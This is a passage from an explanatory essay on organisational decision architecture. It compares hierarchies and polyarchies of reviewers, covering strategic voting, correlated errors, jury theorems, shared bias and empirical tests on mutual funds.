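Competition can also greatly reduce profit in the uniform case. When the share of good projects rises from 57 to 60 per cent, the competing firms relax their standards so much that their combined profit falls from 0.43 to 0.30 per project. If they shared the profit, they would stay strict and earn 0.45.

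### Telling the second reviewer about the first

Sah and Stiglitz point out that if firms in a polyarchy labelled the projects they rejected, each firm could use one threshold for new projects and another for previously rejected ones, although labelling costs something.

Suppose the first reviewer in the example keeps the original threshold. A second reviewer who treats the rejects as new projects loses 5 units per 200 projects, as with fixed error rates. One who knows they are rejects should demand much stronger evidence and approve only about 8 good and 4 bad projects, gaining about 4 units. Knowing which projects were rejected would have no value in a hierarchy, because nobody looks at rejected projects again.

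Koh (1992), in *Human Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making*, studies how reviewers should set thresholds when they judge projects in turn. According to Gupta's summary in *Communication In Organizations* (1997), the second reviewer in a two-reviewer hierarchy should set a lower threshold than the first because the first has already approved every project the second sees. Koh's 1994 article finds the same pattern in longer hierarchies with a fixed order of review, but finds that later reviewers in polyarchies should be stricter.

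One reason to put the strictest reviewer first in a hierarchy, or the most lenient first in a polyarchy, is that it reduces the cost of reviewing by leaving fewer projects for the others to read. Koh argues that the pattern would hold even if reviews were free, because each reviewer sees a better pool than the one before (or a worse one, in a polyarchy). But this assumes that earlier reviewers ignore what happens next. If the first reviewer in a hierarchy considers that an approval matters only when the second agrees, both face the same problem, and Sah and Stiglitz find that they should normally use the same threshold.

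It is more useful for the first reviewer to pass on an estimate than only a verdict. If the second reviewer in the example sees both estimates and makes the decision, the organisation can earn 0.333 per project, compared with 0.297 when reviewers exchange only verdicts. Three reviewers deciding by majority vote with the original threshold earn only slightly more (0.340).

Gupta objects that reviewers in both Koh's model and Sah and Stiglitz's can send only one message. In Gupta's model, two people with private signals can disagree, reconsider and reply, but each further round takes time. If they are patient enough, a committee of two that has to reach agreement always makes the best decision its information allows. More discussion in a hierarchy can help or hurt, depending on how impatient its members are. If they also want different things, the one who speaks first can sometimes get their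 way.

### When a reviewer should vote against the evidence

Some reviewers have no threshold to adjust because they receive only a favourable or an unfavourable signal. Suppose each committee member's signal is favourable for 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz argue that following one's own signal is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other members do. Their condition is that p_G is at least one half, p_B is at most one half, and they are not both exactly one half. If this were right, the error rates could be treated as fixed in any such committee.

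However, their proof compares following the signal only with inverting it, by approving on bad news and rejecting on good news. A member can also approve everything, regardless of the signal. Sah and Stiglitz dismiss this option in a footnote because an organisation coordinating its members' votes would do better to shrink the committee. This argument does not rule out the option for members who choose their own strategies.

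In a committee of three that requires unanimity, a member's vote matters only if the other two approve. If β is 1 and the other two follow their signals, their approvals raise the odds that the project is good to 7.11 to 1. An unfavourable signal divides these odds by 3.5, leaving 2.03 to 1, so a member who receives one should still approve. Under a one-approval rule, a vote matters only if the other two reject. Under the same assumptions, the odds are then just 0.22 to 1 even with a favourable signal, so the member should reject.

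This kind of strategic voting can help the organisation. If one of the three members approves everything, the other two should follow their signals. The committee then works as a hierarchy of two, and its profit rises from 0.243 to 0.275 per project. If nobody can arrange which member does this, each might approve about a fifth of the projects with unfavourable signals, and the committee would earn 0.254. Both figures are well below the 0.340 it would earn by majority vote.

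Honest voting is in every member's interest if the committee requires the right number of approvals, k. When the others vote honestly, a member's vote decides the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of them have favourable signals. The project then has k favourable signals if the member's own is favourable, and k − 1 if it is not. At the best k, projects with k favourable signals make money and those with k − 1 lose it, so members should follow their signals. The political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that jurors who want the same verdict may still have reason to vote against their own information, unless the voting rule is the right one for the evidence.

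Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (1998) applied this reasoning to unanimous juries, where convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to accepting a bad project. If 12 of the example's reviewers vote honestly under unanimity, they accept almost no bad projects but only 7 per cent of good ones. If they all vote strategically in the same way, they accept 60 per cent of good projects and 15 per cent of bad ones, whereas three strategic reviewers accept only 9 per cent of bad ones. A larger unanimous jury can therefore be more likely to convict an innocent defendant, and adding jurors does not eliminate the error. In the example, the share of bad projects accepted approaches 17 per cent as the number of reviewers grows.

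Peter Coughlan replied in 2000 that unanimity works much better if a split jury leads to a retrial or jurors can take a straw poll first. In a straw poll, jurors who want the same verdict can reveal their signals honestly, then vote on the combined evidence. In a laboratory test published the same year, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey found that many participants did vote to convict against their own signal under unanimity. The theory had also predicted that larger juries would convict more innocent defendants, but they did not.

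### Do people respond to the voting rule?

The venture-capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson once lowered its threshold for making an investment to one partner's vote, because its committee kept turning down ventures that later succeeded. Piezunka and Schilke report in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* that the partners then became much less inclined to vote yes, and that the change did not have the intended effect.

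Piezunka and Schilke tested this response in an experiment where participants acted as partners in a venture-capital firm voting on start-ups. Participants were less willing to vote yes when the firm required fewer votes to invest. An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020), reports two experiments and finds a stronger effect among participants who thought they knew less than their colleagues. This fits the theory, since a member with weak evidence should rely more on what the other votes imply.

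A simpler explanation for the same behaviour could be that people feel less responsible for a decision that needs several approvals. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to commit a moral transgression. Votes in favour were more common when more were required, even among votes that decided the outcome. The researchers attribute this to shared guilt. A venture capitalist might similarly vote yes more readily under a majority rule without working out what a deciding vote implies.

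In *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien tested two-person hierarchies and polyarchies in an experiment. Participants saw a red circle on a line and accepted or rejected the image. Its hidden value depended on the circle's size and position, and an accepted image earned or lost a point. In one version of the polyarchy, only the participant who accepted the image received the payoff. In another, both participants shared it. In theory, reviewers who compete should be noticeably more lenient than those who share the payoff, as in the table above, but the difference in incentives had very little effect on what participants did.

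Participants adapted when they had a fixed place in the order of review, but not when the experimenters switched their positions at random. The model with fixed error rates may therefore describe people better when they do not know their place in the process.

Markus Reitzig and Boris Maciejovsky found, in a study cited by Christensen and colleagues, that middle managers pass on fewer ideas when the hierarchy around them is steeper. According to Koh's result, they should pass on more, because more people will check their choices. A manager who worries about looking foolish to several superiors may hold ideas back even when passing them on would be better for the firm.

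### Does a second check weaken the first?

Even reviewers who want the organisation to succeed may put less work into a file if someone else will read it. In the running example, a lone reviewer earns the organisation 0.25 per project by reading files instead of approving them all unread. If a second reviewer is already reading every file, the first adds only 0.025 per project by reading them too.

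Suppose both officers at the bank must sign each loan, they receive the file at the same time, and reading it takes an officer effort equivalent to 0.1. An officer who does not read the file signs it anyway. Each cares about the bank's whole profit, so a lone officer would read every file. With two officers, one may do all the reading while the other just signs. If neither can count on the other to do the reading, each does best to read two thirds of the files at random. One file in nine then goes unread, and the bank earns 0.233 per project before counting effort, less than it would with one officer. If reading took effort equivalent to only 0.05, each officer would read 89 per cent of the files and the bank would earn 0.267, more than it would with one officer.

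Christensen and colleagues found that participants put in less effort when they clearly understood how to take advantage of the arrangement. They suggest that uncertainty about roles could prevent this without extra incentives, but call their results only suggestive. They also cite a 2008 model by Otto Swank and Bauke Visser in which reviewers who decide in sequence free-ride on each other.

Competing firms, by contrast, may spend too much on reviewing. If one firm becomes better at spotting good projects, some of its gain comes from projects the other would have accepted. Each project it rejects also adds to the other's reviewing costs. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that firms overestimate the return to reviewing, but could not establish in general which arrangement leads to more accurate reviews, because firms in a polyarchy also face a worse pool of projects and may set higher thresholds,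 which changes the value of extra information.

### Learning from the organisation's decisions

Reviewers' error rates can also change with experience, and the architecture affects what they experience. Members of an organisation get feedback on the decision it made, which may not be the one they favoured. Piezunka, Aggarwal and Posen (2022), in *The Aggregation–Learning Trade-off*, call learning in this way "learning-by-participating". They find that members can learn poorly in structures that combine their knowledge well.

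The running example suggests one reason. If the organisation learns how a project turns out only by accepting it, the first reviewer in a hierarchy never finds out whether the projects they rejected were good. In a polyarchy, the second reviewer approves 37 of the 90 projects that the first rejects, so the first can learn from the outcomes which of those 37 rejections were mistakes.

### What submitters choose to submit

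Inventors, loan applicants and authors can respond to the arrangement too. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the same reward for an accepted project gives inventors different incentives in different organisations. With fixed error rates, a hierarchy is always less likely than a polyarchy to accept a given project, so it must offer a larger reward to get the same effort from inventors. In the running example, a good project has a 64 per cent chance of acceptance in the hierarchy and a 96 per cent chance in the polyarchy. The hierarchy would have to offer one and a half times the reward to make submitting it equally attractive.

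This conclusion applies to inventors' efforts to bring projects forward, but not necessarily to their efforts to improve them. Turning a bad project into a good one raises its chance of acceptance from 9% to 64% in the hierarchy, a gain of 55 percentage points, and from 51% to 96% in the polyarchy, a gain of 45 points. For the same reward, the hierarchy therefore gives inventors a stronger reason to improve their work.

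The arrangement can also change which ideas inventors submit. Suppose there are 100 good and 100 bad ideas, inventors know which kind they have, and preparing a proposal costs 30 per cent of the reward for acceptance. Inventors with bad ideas will not apply to the hierarchy, which would accept only 9 per cent of their proposals, but they will apply to the polyarchy. Before paying rewards, the hierarchy earns 64 units from good ideas alone, and the polyarchy earns 45 from a mix of good and bad ones. If a proposal instead costs 70 per cent of the reward, nobody applies to the hierarchy, while the polyarchy receives only good ideas and earns 96 units.

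The hierarchy cannot stop reviewing just because all its applicants are good, since the prospect of review keeps bad ones away. This deterrent is weaker if submitters can easily try again after a rejection, as AI agents often can, because each new attempt gives them another chance of acceptance, just as another unit in a polyarchy would.

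## What if the reviewers make the same mistakes?

A second reviewer or a second attempt can change the outcome only if the second verdict can differ from the first. The results so far assume that reviewers err independently, so the verdicts often differ. In the example, the second reviewer approves only 30 per cent of the bad projects that the first approved. But if both loan officers trust the same forged payslip, the second will approve most of the loans that the first did, and requiring a second signature will add little.

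Sah and Stiglitz also need independence for their claim that an organisation could easily reach perfect decisions if reviews cost nothing. Their committee formula multiplies the reviewers' probabilities, which is correct only if one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more likely.

### Where shared errors come from

Reviewers can share errors without influencing each other. A secret ballot stops one juror's vote from affecting another's, but jurors who heard the same lying witness will still tend to be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several such causes: shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. Common training and common standards, such as a bank's lending manual, have the same effect. Researchers have measured shared errors in language models too. The resulting correlation between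 verdicts is usually positive, because one correct verdict suggests that the file was not misleading, which makes the next more likely to be correct.

Reviewers can also come to share errors by seeing earlier verdicts. Suppose the example's reviewers judge a project in turn, each sees all the earlier verdicts, and each wants to be right. Suppose also that half the projects in the pool are good. If the first reviewer rejects the project, the odds that it is good fall to 0.29 to 1. Even a favourable signal would raise the second reviewer's odds only to 0.76 to 1, so the second reviewer rejects the project whatever their own signal, and so does everyone after that. If the first two reviewers approve, everyone after them approves too.

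Economists call this an informational cascade. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) traces the idea to 1992 work by Bikhchandani and colleagues. However long the queue of reviewers, the group settles on accepting about 76 per cent of good projects and 11 per cent of bad ones, which earns about 0.32 per project. Three reviewers who vote without seeing each other's verdicts earn 0.34.

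### Two reviewers with correlated errors

The correlation ρ measures how strongly two reviewers' verdicts move together on projects of the same kind. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always identical. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, then by definition

ρ = (P(both approve) − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging this gives the hierarchy's chance of accepting the project:

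p² + ρp(1 − p)

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, uses the same relation, in a form that also covers voters of unequal ability. The polyarchy accepts the project unless both reviewers reject it, so its chance is 2p minus the chance that both approve, or p(2 − p) − ρp(1 − p). The gap between the two arrangements is therefore

2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The gap was 2p(1 − p) with independent errors, so correlation multiplies it by 1 − ρ. A single reviewer is still halfway between the two arrangements, so the effect of adding a second reviewer, helpful or harmful, is also multiplied by 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.5 for good and bad projects alike, the example's hierarchy earns 0.2625 per project and its polyarchy 0.2375, compared with 0.275 and 0.225 before. At ρ = 1 both earn 0.25, the same as one reviewer. The arrangement then has no effect on what the organisation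 accepts, although the organisation still pays for second reviews.

Negative correlation would widen the gap. Each reviewer in the example approves only 30 per cent of bad projects, so two reviewers could in principle never approve the same one. Their correlation would then be −0.43, and a hierarchy would accept no bad projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls negative correlation a rare but interesting possibility.

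### When reviewers share errors on only one kind of project

A common correlation reduces the stakes of the choice between the two arrangements but does not change which is better. The order can change if reviewers' verdicts are more closely correlated on bad projects than on good ones, or the reverse. With separate correlations ρ_G and ρ_B, the polyarchy earns more if

p_G(1 − p_G)(1 − ρ_G) > β p_B(1 − p_B)(1 − ρ_B)

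Suppose the example's reviewers err independently on good projects, but their errors on bad ones have a correlation of 0.5. The left side is still 0.16, while the right side falls from 0.21 to 0.105, so the polyarchy now earns more. The table sorts 200 projects by verdict, as before.

| Verdicts | Good projects | Bad projects, ρ_B = 0 | Bad projects, ρ_B = 0.5 | Net gain, ρ_B = 0 | Net gain, ρ_B = 0.5 |
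|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 64 | 9 | 19.5 | 55 | 44.5 |
| One approves, one rejects | 32 | 42 | 21 | −10 | 11 |
| Both reject | 4 | 49 | 59.5 | −45 | −55.5 |

Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but the two now disagree about half as many bad projects. A project that splits them is now more likely to be good than bad, so the organisation should accept it. In the hierarchy, the second reviewer still rejects 16 of the 80 good projects that the first approved. When errors were independent, the second reviewer also rejected 21 of the 30 bad projects that the first approved, which more than made up for the loss. With correlated errors, the second reviewer rejects only 10.5 of them, and the hierarchy earns 0.2225 per project, less than one reviewer would earn alone and less than the polyarchy's 0.2775. The polyarchy earns more than the hierarchy once ρ_B passes about 0.24.

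If the correlations are the other way round, with ρ_G at 0.5 and ρ_B at 0, the hierarchy earns 0.315 and the polyarchy 0.185. Shared errors can therefore raise an organisation's profit. A hierarchy benefits when its reviewers agree about good projects, because the second reviewer then wrongly rejects fewer of them. A polyarchy also benefits from agreement, but about bad projects.

Either pattern is plausible. A forger who knows the bank's checklist will produce applications that fool every officer who uses it, which would make ρ_B high, while officers may turn down sound borrowers for reasons unrelated to one another's. Xerox's success with photocopying illustrates the opposite worry, that ρ_G is high. Sah suspects that personal biases matter more when a project is unfamiliar. If the firms in an industry share those biases, a good new idea that one firm rejects is more likely to be rejected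 by the others too, so having many firms helps it less. ρ_G is also hard to measure, because an organisation seldom learns which of its rejected projects were good.

### What more reviewers can achieve

Reviewers' errors on bad projects can be correlated because some of these projects are much more deceptive than others. Suppose a quarter of bad projects are clever imitations of good ones, and each reviewer approves 90 per cent of these. The rest are more obviously bad, and each reviewer approves only 10 per cent of them. Overall, a reviewer still approves 30 per cent of bad projects. Within each group, the reviewers' errors are independent. Across all bad projects, however, the correlation is 0.57, because a bad project that one reviewer has approved is more likely to be an imitation, which the next reviewer will probably approve too.

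The next table shows how this affects committees of different sizes in the balanced pool, assuming errors on good projects remain independent and each committee uses its best k.

| Members | Best k, independent errors | Profit per project | Best k, with imitations | Bad projects accepted | Profit per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 30.0% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.34 | 2 | 26.4% | 0.32 |
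| 5 | 3 | 0.39 | 3 | 25.4% | 0.34 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.42 | 3 | 26.9% | 0.36 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.44 | 4 | 25.6% | 0.37 |

Profit approaches 0.5 as the committee grows if errors are independent, but it cannot exceed 0.375 if some bad projects are imitations, because a large committee that accepts nearly all the good projects also accepts nearly all the imitations. If each review costs 0.02, the best of these committees has five members with independent errors but only three with imitations.

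The best rule for a committee of nine also changes, from six approvals to four, because a stricter rule would lose more good projects than imitations. The earlier argument that every additional approval makes a project more attractive no longer holds. With twelve reviewers, a unanimous approval is slightly more likely to come from a bad project than from a good one, because imitations win approval more easily than good projects do.

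### Jury theorems with dependent votes

Political theorists and statisticians have studied the same problem in juries. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. This result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, corresponds to Sah and Stiglitz's result that a large enough committee makes no mistakes.

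*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) replaces the independent signals with one body of evidence that every juror sees. The truth affects the jurors' votes only through this evidence. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would, and jurors misinterpret it independently of one another. The evidence itself may mislead, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

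For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 90 per cent of cases and each juror interprets it correctly 80 per cent of the time. One juror then reaches the right verdict in 74 per cent of cases and a majority of three in about 82 per cent, but no jury can exceed 90 per cent. When the evidence points the wrong way, adding jurors makes the right verdict less likely. A single juror reaches it in 20 per cent of those cases, by misreading the evidence, and a majority of three in only about 10 per cent.

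Treating votes as independent once all the common causes are held fixed doesn't rescue Condorcet's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Among cases in which a convincing witness lied, jurors may err independently, but they are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann therefore assume only that easy cases are at least as common as equally misleading ones. Larger groups then still do better, but their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the common facts favour the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer. In the example with imitations, that limit is 75 per cent for bad projects.

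A weak correlation need not impose a ceiling. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that majorities can do well if the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate the result as a guarantee that a majority of n voters is right with probability at least

d² / (σ² + d²)

Here d is n times the amount by which the voters' average accuracy exceeds one half, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, including the covariances between them. For a very large group with equal accuracy p and equal correlation ρ, the guarantee becomes

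(p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + ρp(1 − p)]

If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, this bound guarantees that a majority will be right at least 85 per cent of the time when ρ is 0.1, but only 65 per cent when ρ is 0.3. Once ρ passes about 0.14, the bound no longer guarantees that even a very large committee will be more accurate than one member.

A simple model of an opinion leader reaches exactly that limit. Boland and colleagues used such models in 1989, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates them into covariances and correlation coefficients. Suppose each reviewer copies the leader's verdict with probability c and otherwise judges independently, and everyone, including the leader, is right 80 per cent of the time. The correlation between two followers is then c². When the leader is wrong, a share 0.8(1 − c) of the followers are still right, and in a large committee they outvote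 the rest if c is below 0.375 (a correlation below 0.14). If c is higher, a very large committee reproduces the leader's verdict. For example, if reviewers copy the leader 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 86 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of a much larger committee falls towards 80 per cent, the same as the leader's.

Ladha's guarantee can also understate a majority's accuracy, because it uses only correlations between pairs. If nine voters err independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time, the guaranteed accuracy of a majority vote is 84 per cent, but its true accuracy is 98 per cent. Negative correlation between voters raises the guarantee. Arrhenius and Markström imagine a group in which exactly a bare majority is right on every vote, and every such majority is equally likely. If the group is large, each member is barely more accurate than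 a coin toss, but the majority is always right.

Kaniovski shows that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine what three or more voters will decide. If all correlations among three or more voters are zero, positive correlation between pairs makes a majority less accurate. Under another assumption about the missing information, it has no effect. In the running example, if three reviewers each approve 30 per cent of bad projects and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, a two-of-three rule could accept anything from 19.5 to 40.5 per cent of them. The lowest figure applies if no bad project gets exactly two approvals, and the highest if none gets exactly one. With independent errors the figure was 21.6 per cent. For a hierarchy or polyarchy of two, ρ_G and ρ_B are enough to calculate the result, but for a larger organisation the calculation also depends on how often whole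 groups of reviewers fail together.

Peleg and Zamir's *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2008) extends the theorem to voters who differ in ability and whose votes are dependent. Large groups can remain reliable if each member's errors are correlated with those of only a few neighbours. Marcus Pivato proved in 2017 that a group's probability of being right approaches one if the average covariance between voters becomes small enough as the group grows. Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who copy or oppose their contacts. Majorities were less accurate, and votes more strongly correlated, in networks with a few highly connected hubs than in ring-shaped networks.

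### Adding a shared bias to the model

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, builds shared bias into a model of reviewers arranged in stages. Each reviewer gives a candidate a score equal to the candidate's true quality plus a lasting bias and random noise. The bias depends on the candidate's features and has three parts: one common to all reviewers, one shared by reviewers on the same panel, and one personal to each reviewer. If the bias is zero and reviewers approve candidates whose scores pass a fixed threshold, the model gives the same results as Sah and Stiglitz's.

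Averaging the scores of k reviewers removes noise and personal bias, but not the bias they share. If ρ is the correlation between the parts of their biases that vary from panel to panel, the panel reduces that bias as much as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reviewers would. Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1. Their average contains only 29 per cent as much random noise as one reviewer's score, so they will look consistent while remaining almost as biased as a single reviewer. As k grows, the expression approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent members.

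Arbuzov also simulates employers with three interviewers, each biased for or against a group of applicants whose membership is unrelated to quality. Some employers average the three scores and hire above a bar. Others let any interviewer veto an applicant, which is a hierarchy. When the correlation between the interviewers' biases rises from 0 to 1, the group's share of hires, relative to its share of applicants, varies more from employer to employer. The spread rises from 0.32 to 0.50 with averaging and from 0.31 to 0.48 with vetoes. The choice of interviewers affects this spread far more than the method of combining their judgements.

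The combining rule matters more for the quality of hires and the number of interviews. Hires chosen by averaging are 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to succeed, but averaging takes three interviews per applicant, compared with about 1.45 when the first veto ends the process.

In another simulation, two panels of eight screen the applicants, and either a new panel of eight or one executive makes the final cut. If panel members' biases are independent, the group's share of hires varies between firms by 8.4 percentage points with a new panel and 13.9 with an executive. If the biases have a correlation of 0.8, the share varies more with the panel (17.5 points) than with the executive (15.0). In that case, it varies less with the executive only because the executive's choices are noisier, and the executive's hires succeed 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 85.9 per cent for the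 panel's.

Organisations cannot find a shared bias by checking how often their reviewers agree. When two reviewers score the same case, any bias they share cancels out of the difference between their scores. Two separate committees with the same bias will agree more often than unbiased ones. Arbuzov recommends repeatedly scoring cases whose right answers are known.

The evidence for the model is thin. The model offers possible explanations for 31 patterns in the research literature, but Arbuzov compares the size of the effect with measurements for only one, the disagreement between two committees that reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Given the measured correlation between the committees' scores in 2014, the model predicts that 48.1 per cent of the papers one committee accepted would be rejected by the other, and the actual figure was 49.5 per cent. That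 calculation does not include bias, so the match does not test the new element of the model. Arbuzov has not estimated the bias of any real panel, and the simulated reviewers do not communicate, learn or act strategically. Arbuzov also does not compute votes or compare a hierarchy with a polyarchy under shared bias, so it is unclear how far the reversal in the two-reviewer case carries over to the paper's richer setting.

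### When one person appoints the reviewers

Reviewers can also resemble each other because the same person chose them. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, model an economy in which the head of each organisation appoints a successor and all the subordinates. A good manager appoints a good one with probability q₁, and a bad manager does so with a lower probability, q₂. An economy is more centralised if more of its managers work in large organisations, where one head makes many appointments.

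In the long run, the probability that any given manager is good is

q₂ / (1 − q₁ + q₂)

Centralised and decentralised economies have the same number of good managers on average. But the number varies more in a centralised economy, because many appointments depend partly on how good one head is.

For example, suppose q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.3, so that 60 per cent of managers are good. If two managers come from separate appointers, both are good 36 per cent of the time and both are bad 16 per cent of the time. If one head appoints both, these figures rise to 42 and 22 per cent. The correlation between the two managers' quality is then (q₁ − q₂)², the square of the head's influence, as it was for followers of an opinion leader. Here it is 0.25. Of ten managers, six are good on average under either system, but the standard deviation is 2.8 with one head and 1.5 with ten separate appointers.

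Whether this variability hurts depends on how managers affect output. If each additional good manager adds less than the one before, the centralised economy produces less on average. If each adds more, because good managers make each other more productive, the centralised economy produces more on average, though a society that dislikes risk may still prefer the steadier system.

Sah and Stiglitz also analyse a case in which managers choose projects as well as people, with a hierarchy in the centralised economy and a polyarchy in the decentralised one. They assume that bad managers accept projects at random and that the pool is balanced. If good and bad managers accept the same share of projects, profit is proportional to the number of good managers, so variability has no effect on average profit. The decentralised economy then earns more if managers are strict and less if they are lenient,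 as in the model with fixed error rates.

Sah applies the argument about variability to governments. A country that concentrates authority may get an unusually capable leader or a disastrous one. Sah's examples are Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Idi Amin of Uganda. The successes of a few centralised developing countries are therefore weak evidence for centralisation, since most developing countries of the period were also centralised and did poorly. The comparison is loose and doesn't try to separate centralisation from other causes. Centralisation is more dangerous if a country cannot easily recover from a very bad period, because the damage done by one bad ruler can then last beyond the next good ruler's time in power.

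A defender of centralisation could reply that a society will choose its leaders more carefully if it has only a few of them. Sah grants that selection on merit is better than bribery or nepotism. But he argues that candidates learn to pass whatever test the selectors set, and that nobody can foresee which qualities will be most useful later. A larger group of decision makers is more likely to include some with those qualities.

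## Do real organisations err as the model predicts?

If reviewers give the same verdicts under both rules, a polyarchy accepts everything a hierarchy would, and possibly more, so this part of the model's prediction is almost certain to hold. Data from real organisations can show whether verdicts change with the rule and how much the two rules' results differ in practice. The size of that difference depends on how independent the reviewers' errors are.

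Data for testing the model are scarce, because few organisations keep a record of the projects they turned down, and an organisation chart rarely shows who can approve what. Csaszar found an exception in mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and other assets. US funds report their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see which stocks a fund bought and which it passed over, then use later returns to judge those choices.

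### A test on 609 mutual funds

Csaszar describes the study as the first large-sample test of Sah and Stiglitz's model. It covers 609 US stock funds, which made 153,457 purchases over ten quarters from late 2004 to early 2007. Csaszar and an assistant classified each fund by reading its one-page profile from Morningstar, an investment research firm. They classified a fund as a polyarchy, in which any manager may buy, if the profile described two managers each running half the portfolio. They classified it as a hierarchy, in which decisions must be unanimous, if the whole team vetted every decision. They agreed on 96 per cent of the funds.

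Csaszar assumed that a fund chose from the stocks it had held at some point in the last seven quarters. The average fund had 195 such stocks and bought 16 a quarter. A stock counted as good if its return over the next quarter was at least the average for the fund's list. Csaszar measured false acceptances by adding up the fund's losses on the bad stocks it bought, and false rejections by adding up the gains on the good stocks it did not buy.

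Funds differ in size and in the stocks they follow, so Csaszar compared each one with 100,000 simulated portfolios, each containing the same number of stocks drawn at random from the same list. A score of 0 means the fund's error equalled the random average, and a score of 1 means it was one standard deviation above that average.

| Average per fund | Unanimous (233 funds) | Single manager (324) | Any manager may buy (52) |
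|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks bought per quarter | 15.9 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Stocks held | 91.5 | 138.6 | 171.1 |
| Score for missed gains | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Score for bad purchases | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The two team structures differ in the directions the model predicts. Funds in which any manager may buy scored about 0.16 lower on missed gains than funds in which all managers must agree, and 0.15 to 0.18 higher on bad purchases. Each difference is about a third of the standard deviation across the sample. The differences remained statistically significant when Csaszar adjusted for the size of the fund and its parent firm, its market risk and its investment style.

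The evidence on single managers is weaker. They scored between the two team structures on both error measures, but did not differ significantly from unanimous teams. They also bought slightly fewer stocks per quarter than unanimous teams, whereas the model predicts they would buy more.

### How much the fund results confirm

The gap in purchases is much smaller than the model with fixed error rates implies. If two independent managers who must agree buy 16 of 195 stocks, each approves about 29 per cent of the list. If either could buy alone, the same managers would buy about 96 stocks a quarter, not 26. This is a rough calculation from averages, but the difference is too large to come from rounding. Fund managers have limited money to invest, so they probably demand more of a stock when nobody else filters their choices. They may also share many opinions, which would make their decisions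 less independent than the calculation assumes.

The gap could arise even without errors of judgement. One fund in the sample let three firms pick ten stocks each, and such a fund will usually hold more stocks than one whose team makes a single list.

The error scores are hard to interpret because they remove one effect that the model predicts. In the model, a polyarchy makes more false acceptances because it accepts more projects. The scores remove this effect by using random portfolios that contain as many stocks as the fund bought. When the number of purchases is fixed, every extra bad stock takes the place of a good one, so if the scores only counted stocks, a fund with more bad purchases would always have more missed gains too.

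The two scores can move in opposite directions only because they also reflect the size of each gain or loss. Suppose that six stocks return −5, −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 per cent, and two funds buy three each. The first fund buys the stocks returning −5, 3 and 4, and the second buys those returning −2, 1 and 3. Each fund has one loser and two winners, and its returns add up to 2. But the first fund scores 5 for bad purchases and 1 for missed gains, while the second scores 2 and 4.

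Csaszar's results therefore mean that funds that let any one manager buy a stock chose stocks with wider swings in both directions. The model's mechanism may still explain this, if managers disagree most about volatile stocks and teams that require unanimity reject the stocks they disagree about. Another possible explanation is that managers take more risks when they each run only part of the portfolio.

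Structure also explains only 3 per cent of the variation between funds in the number of purchases (on a logarithmic scale) and less than 1 per cent of the variation in each error score. Csaszar expected a small effect because stock returns are close to unpredictable, and argues that finding any effect in such a setting is encouraging. That unpredictability also makes the funds a poor test of which structure is better. The two scores add up to almost exactly zero for all three structures, so none beat random picking overall. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones, but there is no sign that these funds could.

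Csaszar found no significant effect of structure on errors in selling. Fund managers said in interviews that they deliberate over purchases, but often sell for tax reasons or through stop-loss orders, which sell a stock automatically when its price falls to a set level. Csaszar argues that a hidden difference between the funds would probably have affected sales as well. The lack of an effect on sales therefore makes some rival explanations less likely, although a preference for volatile stocks might affect mainly purchases.

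Csaszar took the funds' structures from a single set of profiles, dated December 2007, after the last purchases in the sample. This probably caused few mistakes, since only 4 of 500 funds that Morningstar followed changed structure during 2007. But with only one set of profiles, Csaszar could not compare the same fund before and after a change. The funds had also chosen their own structures. Fewer than 1 per cent of funds required an intermediate number of approvals, and Csaszar left them out, so the study does not test committees that decide by majority.

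Another weakness is that Csaszar assumed managers had to agree whenever a profile named several but did not explain how they worked together. Some of those teams may have had a dominant member. In an essay in *Essays on Mutual Fund Performance and Predictability*, Xia (2022) and coauthors Saurin Patel and Sergei Sarkissian use hand-collected data on US stock funds run by teams. They find that funds with lead managers earn 0.75 percentage points a year less than those run by equals, after adjusting for five standard sources of risk.

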